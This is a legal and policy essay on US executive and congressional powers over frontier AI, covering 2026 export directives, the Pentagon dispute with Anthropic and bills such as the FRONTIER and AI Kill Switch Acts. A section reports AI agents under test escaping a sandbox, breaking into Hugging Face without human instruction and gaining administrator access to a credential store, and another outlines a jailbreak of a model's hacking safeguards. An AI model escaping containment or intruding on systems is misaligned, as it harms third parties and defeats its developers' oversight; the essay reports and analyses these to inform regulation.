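- Congress has been silent. A bare order that every developer submit its models for testing would probably land here, and the President would have to find the power in Article II of the Constitution.
- Congress has decided otherwise. Suppose Congress passed a law that made testing voluntary, and a President then made it compulsory. He would be in the weakest position of all, as Truman was.

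It follows that a light federal statute could leave the President with less power over AI than he has while Congress does nothing.

Relying on an old statute is also riskier than it was when Biden signed his order. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides a question of vast economic and political significance. Whether frontier models may be sold is very likely such a question. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) favours letting an agency approve or refuse models, but concludes that the doctrine and other rules of administrative law would require new legislation first.

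In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. For the previous forty years, courts had usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading. If the Commerce Department claimed that the word "facilities" in the Defense Production Act covered a training run, a judge would no longer have to defer to it. The ruling matters less where Congress has explicitly given the executive discretion, as it has in export control.

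The most recent warning came in February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* on the tariffs Trump had imposed on most imports under IEEPA. The Court held by six votes to three that the statute's power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to tax. Three of the six also relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. The ruling left intact the President's power to block foreign transactions, so it would not necessarily defeat a ban on selling Kestrel abroad. But it suggests that a majority of the Court will not read a large new power into a general verb, even in an emergency statute about foreign affairs.

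The First Amendment limits Congress as well as the President. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. The courts treated source code, which people can read, as protected expression, but the appeals court did not extend this to the object code that a machine runs. Its decision never became binding precedent. Mark and Scher infer that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. LawAI also thought the argument for restricting weights was stronger, because people can't read them, but considered the law very uncertain.

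AI research has stronger legal protection than AI products. If officials classified AI research to stop its publication, Mark and Scher expect courts to treat this as a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. The government would then have to prove a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat. The NSA's proposed rules on sensitive cryptographic research could face the same objection if they became compulsory. Because the companies agreed to pause, the agency did not have to answer that objection.

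### Three cases

The powers are easier to compare when applied to the same model. Suppose Kestrel is very good at hacking, and Halden either sells access to it over the internet, keeps it inside the company to help build its successor, or posts its weights for anyone to download.

| Power | Access on sale | Used only inside Halden | Weights open to download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Before harm, for foreign users | Before harm, for foreign staff | Doubtful before posting; generally no reach afterwards |
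| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Before harm, to collect information | Before harm, to collect information | Before harm, to collect information |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Before harm in theory; untested | Before harm in theory; untested | Before posting in theory; untested |
| IEEPA | Before harm, for foreign customers in a declared emergency | Only if a foreign party is involved | Doubtful, because of the exception for informational materials |
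| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Before harm in theory, in war or emergency; untested | Before harm in theory, in war or emergency; untested | Little use once copies have spread |
| Contract conditions | Before harm, if Halden accepts them | Before harm, if Halden accepts them | Before posting, if Halden accepts them |
| FTC Act, section 5 | Usually after harm; earlier if injury to consumers is likely | Weak, unless the model injures consumers or Halden misleads them | Usually after harm; cannot recall copies |
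| Hacking and weapons crimes | After a crime or attempt, mainly against the user | After a crime, if prosecutors can prove intent or knowledge | After a crime or attempt, mainly against the user |

The model on sale is the best covered of the three. The law offers the least coverage for the model that Halden keeps to itself, because there may be no sale, foreign customer or consumer. Requiring a licence for foreign staff could badly disrupt the work, since American laboratories employ many researchers from abroad, but it would not make the work safer. Officials would have to rely mostly on reports and contract terms. This gap matters because a model can escape its developer's control before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

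Officials might find a lawful way to delay the release of open weights, but after release, copies can sit on thousands of private machines around the world, and no order to Halden can retrieve them.

A defender of presidential power could fairly object that the table treats each power separately, when a President can combine them. A developer that may lose its contracts, need an export licence and face an FTC inquiry in the same year has strong reasons to cooperate. LawAI also thought that partial measures could contribute to an effective whole. This combined pressure explains well why companies agree to requests. It also supports the critics who see de facto licensing, because Congress granted these powers for other purposes.

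Ball and Frazier thought the government did not need to force developers to submit their models for testing, because the leading ones already gave theirs to the Commerce Department's testing centre and none would want to be the company that skipped a federal test before a wave of cyberattacks. If a test showed that an attack was likely to follow a release, the director of CISA could draw on a federal fund to help states, utilities and businesses find and repair their weak points, but only after determining that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". These powers are suited to helping possible victims prepare, but they do not restrain the developer.

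### The Hugging Face incident

The enforcement powers had their first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack with some of their safeguards reduced. As Cohen and colleagues recount, the models were in a sandbox, a sealed test environment whose one link to the outside ran through another company's software. On 9 July the models found a flaw in that software and reached the open internet. Two days later, without any human telling them to, they broke into Hugging Face's live systems.

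Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and described about 17,000 actions. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days after the event. Anthropic then reviewed its test records and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed.

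If a human hacker had done this, a prosecutor would probably have had a simple case. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the published reports on OpenAI would read like an indictment containing a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) requires intent, and Leonard Bailey, who once led cybersecurity work in the Justice Department's computer crime unit, said he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under current law. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports both views.

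Some lawyers think a case is possible. Cohen and colleagues point to a clause about a person who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that switching off safeguards on a capable hacking model that can reach the internet could be reckless. They also cite the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers without further instructions from him.

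Both arguments are vulnerable because the clause they cite requires the entry to be intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had tried, though badly, to contain its models. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, offered a better argument for future cases. He told Johnson that after several such incidents, a company can no longer say it did not know what its agents might do. Prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that knowing the risk of a break-in amounts to intending it.

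The White House responded by following the case, Revell (2026) reported on 23 July in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*. The FBI had received an alert before OpenAI noticed the attack, according to a Reuters account in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The FBI's response to the alert is not public.

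The clearest federal action came from the FTC, which Trump had left out of his list. It opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies during the summer, which a spokesperson confirmed on 30 September (Associated Press, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and covered documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Curi's story. The FTC also planned to make executives testify.

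By early December, nearly five months after the break-in, there was no public sign that any federal agency had sued or prosecuted OpenAI over it, or had used enforcement action to require the company to change how it tests its models. An investigation can take years, so this does not prove that the law is useless.

Even so, OpenAI said in August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Fear of liability may have played a part, but OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had just suffered a public embarrassment, so it is hard to know how much the threat of enforcement influenced the decision.

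The states went further than the federal government. In early August, fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*), and Alabama issued a subpoena later that month. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. He asked for an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation.

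The complaint also shows how much officials had not known. Stanciuc reported that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. In one case, the agents gained administrator access to the system that stores the company's passwords and keys. Bonta said that even with a subpoena, his office received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

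California has a new AI statute that gives plaintiffs an advantage the CFAA lacks. Since 1 January 2026, it has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in the state's civil courts that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A legal nonprofit relied on this statute to block that defence when it sued OpenAI on 29 September under the state's older computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

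In Washington, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had opened his own inquiry in September with a letter to Altman that asked, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" (quoted in Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Federal law had still not settled that question in December. OpenAI objected that California's suit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory faces. This is a weak defence, but enforcement against one company does have a real limit, because an injunction against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic, whose models had also broken out of their tests.

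## How the government used its powers against Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 the government used two of these powers against Anthropic, first to loosen its safeguards and then to tighten one. In the winter the Pentagon used purchasing law to shut the company out of defence work because it would not drop two limits on what the military could do with Claude. In June the Commerce Department used export law to restrict Anthropic's newest models, three days after one of them was released to the public.

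### The export directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June as a public version of Mythos 5, with added safeguards against using it for hacking. Government testers had tried to break those safeguards beforehand. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had then approved the release (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

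At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign staff in the United States. Lutnick set no end date and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He mentioned the risk that foreign military intelligence services would get the models, but *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in News Times, found no explanation in the letter of why the restrictions were necessary. The administration had first contacted the company that day, so Anthropic seems to have had a few hours' warning at most.

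Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company described this as the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The shutdown made every customer feel the effects of the order, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observed that it may also have served a political purpose.

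The government did not publish the letter, so early commentators had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed to the rules on weapons of mass destruction, which the department had often used to restrict chip sales. That guess was wrong. Reuters and Bloomberg reporters later saw copies of the letter, and the law firm Mayer Brown identified two other provisions in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

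- 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 export control act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- 15 CFR 744.22(b), an export regulation, allows the department to demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia.

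Neither provision fits easily. The regulation is tied to particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to all foreigners, including Canadians as well as Russians. Mayer Brown called that unprecedented.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. If an engineer in Lyon sends a question to Kestrel on a computer in Oregon, no part of the model leaves the United States. BIS, the department's export-control bureau, had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions were still on its website. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS the power that Lutnick assumed he already had. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, partly by arguing that it exceeded the statute, which is one of the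 few arguments the 2018 act allows.

### How serious the flaw was

The directive followed a warning from Amazon. One of its researchers believed they had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's refusals, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials. According to press reports that Mayer Brown summarised, the method gave access to Fable's full hacking ability, including its ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

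Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few simple, known vulnerabilities. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. It conceded that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and warned that applying this standard to all developers would stop nearly all new releases.

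Anthropic had an interest in calling the flaw minor, but it had outside support. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Hoefer (2026) noted in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that at least one security researcher who had seen the underlying work considered it defensive research.

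Hoefer also mentioned a report that officials were worried about a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos and copying its abilities. The report had a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with it. If the report is true, it would explain the reference to military intelligence better than the jailbreak does. It would also help explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5, which Anthropic had not put on general release.

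Even if everyone agreed on the facts of the jailbreak, officials would still have to decide which test to apply. One test is whether Fable lets an adversary do something that other available models do not. Under that test, Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5, if accurate, is a nearly complete defence. A stricter test is whether Fable has a dangerous ability, regardless of what else is on the market. Hoefer thought critics were too quick to dismiss the stricter test, because nobody can take back an ability after it has spread. But almost every frontier model has some dangerous ability, so this test does not explain why Lutnick restricted one company's models and left its competitors' alone.

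### The easing and the questions from Congress

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily after the shutdown. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to say he had decided that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for some trusted partners to have Mythos 5. He lifted the licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

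Lutnick did not explain in public what had changed. He credited "significant progress" and wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also reserved the right to tighten the licence rule again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. The restriction began with a reported flaw in one product and ended, at least for Mythos, with a promise about how Anthropic would release future models. Congress wrote the export statute to control what goes abroad, and there is no sign that it had such bargains in mind.

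Fable 5 stayed offline during the talks, according to The Next Web's *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group* (2026). By 17 July, S&P Global (2026) was describing the controls as temporary and reporting that BIS had partially reversed them after about two and a half weeks of negotiations.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, Sam Liccardo, Ted Lieu, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the decision (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what tests the finding was based on, whether other companies' models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and what it had to do to regain access. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, section 4817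 requires before officials can control an emerging technology.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, testified at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July that the directive had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not necessarily consult them before sending an is-informed letter.

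That answer is reasonable for section 744.22(b), which is a rule about such letters, but less satisfactory for section 4817, which Lutnick had also cited and which the four members were asking about.

Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should be examining the agency's policies rather than paying for more enforcement.

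Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order. Trump had presented that path as voluntary. Critics who called the system de facto licensing had inferred the threat from what happened to Anthropic, and Kessler more or less confirmed it.

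### The quarrel over two limits on Claude

The dispute with the Pentagon was about safeguards that Anthropic had written itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could select a target and fire without a human decision.

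That autumn the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing surveillance law does not account for what AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

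Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th.

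At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out where necessary. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who does business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Anthropic received formal letters on 4 March. That morning Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had set out the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum, was still emailing Amodei about contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here."

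### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes, each with its own procedure for court challenges, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. Congress wrote both laws to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems, but defined the risk differently in each.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
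| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | Designation blocked, March 2026 | Designation left in force, 8 April 2026 |
| Main ruling | Designation set aside, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against letting judges manage the military's AI purchases during an armed conflict, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had said it could lose hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions.

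By the time Judge Rita Lin gave her main ruling in California, the government had backed away from Michael's central claim that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic showed that it has no access to the models it delivers to the Pentagon, and the government conceded that Claude is technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was that officials could not trust a company that had criticised them in the press.

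Lin found that this was unlawful retaliation for protected speech. She also held that Hegseth had denied Anthropic a fair hearing, and that he had no legal authority to make military suppliers stop doing unrelated business with it. She did not question the Pentagon's right to buy its AI from someone else.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. He read "manipulate" to cover any deliberate control of how a product works, so the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could not alter a delivered model, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon will need new versions. Katsas also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation, which had left officials unsure that the model would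 work when they needed it. Lin had noted of the same episode that Amodei told the Pentagon, before the designation, that Anthropic had no objection.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant the law to cover hostile and deceptive acts, such as planting hidden code, not a supplier's open enforcement of its contract. She warned that, on the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

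The two rulings disagree mainly about motive. Katsas found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, while Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic. The rulings conflict less over the statutes, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Anthropic's refusal explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but it explains much less well why a company that makes boots for the army should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department. The D.C. Circuit was not reviewing that part of Hegseth's order.

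On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. A developer that wants defence contracts therefore has good reason to hesitate to write limits on use into its terms.

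### A real danger or a disfavoured company

Supporters of the June directive see it as a fast response to a real danger. Officials learned that a model known for its hacking ability might have a weakness in its safeguards, and they acted within three days of its release. They eased the directive two weeks later, after the company had worked with them. Congress could not have acted that fast. Mayer Brown had doubts about the law but accepted that the reported abilities of Fable and Mythos gave the department some factual basis for fearing that foreign intelligence services might use the models.

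Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, defended the designation in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argued that Lin underrated the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. This is a good argument for changing suppliers but a weaker one for calling the old supplier a security threat, particularly when the NSA and other agencies were reportedly adopting Mythos within weeks.

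Critics make two charges about the June order, and the evidence for them is uneven. The first is that the government did not explain the order, and the public record largely supports this. Lutnick published neither the letter nor the technical findings behind it, and Kessler confirmed that other departments did not review it. No developer could have read in advance what would trigger such an order or end it.

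They also suspect that Anthropic suffered because the administration disliked it. Lin's finding of retaliation makes this more plausible, but she was judging what Trump and Hegseth did in February and March, and a different department made the June decision. Other facts make dislike a less likely motive. Officials had reportedly cleared Fable for release, and they restored part of Anthropic's access within two weeks. In the same month they also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, though without threatening prosecution.

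The government could do a lot to settle the matter by publishing CAISI's test results for Fable, along with results for competing models on the same tasks. If Fable gave attackers much more help than GPT-5.5 did, the directive would look justified in substance, whatever its legal faults. If the results were about equal, officials would have to explain why they restricted only Anthropic.

In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as a statute sets out a fair and open procedure "grounded in technical facts". The company has a commercial interest in such a law, which would give it notice and bind its competitors too. But the law would also give officials a firmer power to stop Anthropic's own models than the one Lutnick had to piece together from export rules.

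## The case for an act of Congress

By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was asking for a statute, and Google and OpenAI had also published plans for federal legislation, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Think tanks that rarely agree about regulation had concluded that Congress should write the rules. They wanted very different rules but gave overlapping reasons for preferring a statute.

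One reason to act by statute is that it applies to every developer that fits its definitions, including one founded next year. An export letter or an FTC settlement binds one company, and the September accord covers six. A statute can also cover a model that Halden keeps for its own use, which existing law barely regulates.

A statute can also outlast the President who signs it. Trump revoked Biden's order on his own, but repealing an act takes a vote in both chambers. A hostile President can still keep a law from being enforced by cutting the regulator's staff or telling it to bring no cases. Congress can reduce that risk by giving someone else the right to sue. Under the main House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), state attorneys general could seek penalties from the largest developers. However, the bill weakens this protection by making a state's case wait if the US Attorney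 General files one over the same violations. A reluctant administration could therefore file a case and then do very little to pursue it.

Halden would also get fair warning. Before it spent a billion dollars training Kestrel, its lawyers could look up who decides whether the model is safe, what evidence counts and where to appeal, none of which Anthropic could have looked up on 12 June.

After the events of 2026, the most important reason for an act of Congress may be that it can bind the government as well as the companies. A President's legal position is weakest when he defies Congress, but Congress has so far decided almost nothing about frontier AI. Officials have improvised with export and purchasing laws. Congress could tell them which power to use on a dangerous model and forbid them to use the others.

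### Why left and right both ask for one

In a Brookings Institution commentary, *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) want to replace what they call a "secretive, ad hoc licensing system" with an open one. A neutral technical agency such as NIST would set the standards, approved independent auditors would apply them, and a government body would license each frontier model. As in American merger review, an application would count as approved after a set time. The standards would cover only cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control, at least at first.

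The commentary also argues that the new law would not matter if officials kept the export power they used as a "kill switch" on Mythos and Fable, because an official who found the law inconvenient could send another letter. This is its best point, and it applies to any bill that adds a new power and leaves the old ones unchanged.

The Center for American Progress worries that a President will use control over models to help his party or his family's investments, while the Cato Institute worries more about arbitrary power and the cost of regulation. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) reviewed a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and concluded that a federal law could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaced state laws, because a patchwork of them is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The centre-right American Action Forum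 argued in *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* that without a clear statute, governments and developers may be unsure how to manage advanced systems.

People who agree that Congress rather than the President should set the safeguards may still disagree about how strict the law should be, because a statute can loosen safeguards as well as impose them. The Center for American Progress has campaigned against the SANDBOX Act, which it describes in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026) as an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation.

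### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft covered frontier models as well as workforce training, free speech and international cooperation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but noted that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it.

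On 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues, two from each party, introduced a narrower bill that they had developed as part of the same framework. Obernolte's office announced it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The duties in it increase with the size of the developer:

- Any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on the model when it releases it, and must tell the government about critical safety incidents.
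- A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an independent audit every year.
- A company with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years must also hire a licensed private verifier, which judges whether its protections are good enough.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks, after public comment. Developers would still write their own frameworks, but they would have to cover subjects such as the security of their model weights. Penalties for violations could reach $1 million a day.

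A developer's risk reduction counts as "good enough" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. This is a cost-benefit test, and it could produce odd results. If Halden could show that Kestrel would add hundreds of billions of dollars to the economy, a verifier might have to accept a higher chance of mass death than any aviation regulator would tolerate. Much would depend on the minimum requirements and on how verifiers estimated benefits that nobody has yet seen.

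The Secretary of Commerce could stop a model by finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power covers a model's development and internal use as well as its release. Suppose he concludes that Kestrel is about to help someone black out a region:

1. He serves a provisional order on Halden, which takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days. He must first give Halden a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless he explains in writing that the danger is too close.
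2. Halden has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. He has to hand over the information he relied on, and he carries the burden of proof.
3. If he still sees the danger, he issues a final order with written reasons and publishes it, with redactions where necessary. It lasts 90 days, and he needs a new finding to renew it.
4. Halden can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

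Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days. A developer that defied an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for ten years.

This procedure is much fairer than the one Anthropic faced in June. But until the final order, a court could hear only constitutional claims. A mistaken order could therefore keep Kestrel offline for about six weeks with no review outside the department that issued it, whereas some Mythos users regained access after two weeks.

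Section 8(l) of the draft addresses the worry about export letters. It would make these orders the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason.

Whether the clause applies depends on the reason the official gives, which leaves a gap. Lutnick justified the June directive by the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models, and Hegseth justified his designation by Anthropic's reliability as a supplier. A government lawyer could argue that neither reason was an imminent catastrophic risk, so section 8(l) did not apply. The clause also does little about requests that a company quietly accepts, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, because somebody has to sue to enforce it.

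The FRONTIER Act, now H.R. 9925, was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it does not become law before this Congress ends in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On the same day, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act*, H.R. 9917 (U.S. Congress, 2026). It has the simpler aim of requiring developers of the most expensive models to keep the technical ability to slow the models, cut off users or shut the models down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to use that ability. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

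The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, while the order stayed in force. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The developer could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of its issuance.

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office cited the summer's two incidents as reasons for the bill: OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and the Commerce Department's need to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. But the bill might not cover either case. An order can be issued only after a "covered incident", such as a model subverting its controls or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and a reported jailbreak in Fable was not one.

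The drafters also excluded anything that happens during structured testing, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. The government could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the models reached the internet. That is probably the better reading, but a law meant for emergencies should not depend on it.

### The blueprints from ARI, OpenAI and Amodei

ARI would give the government a larger role. Federal regulators would write binding minimum standards, with advice from developers, and government examiners would check every covered company from the start. The blueprint covers any developer that has trained or started training a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It also covers models used only inside the company.

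Under ARI's version, a small group of senior officials could halt a model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, Halden would have to wait for a final order and then sue. ARI's version protects the company better, and it also protects the public from an official who stops a model for political reasons, but it gives the government less time to gather evidence about a new kind of danger.

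ARI also wants developers to report how much of their own research they have handed over to AI. Each company would file confidential figures every quarter, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous research and the share of results that a human had checked, and would report any major change within four business days. Officials have very little of this information now, and without it they could fail to notice when development outpaced their standards.

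OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on 2 June, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The company wrote that governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules. It proposed making CAISI permanent and, once the centre had enough staff and expertise, requiring developers to have their most capable models evaluated there before public release. But CAISI would only recommend changes. Developers would publish the findings, explain how they had responded and decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, they could release it without penalty.

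The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, pointed out in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. If Congress passed the law and then cut CAISI's budget, it would remove most of the safeguard. Beier and MacCarthy's deadline for licences carries a similar risk. The institute also questioned OpenAI's plan to create a profession of private assessors, because with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessments might be faster and more independent.

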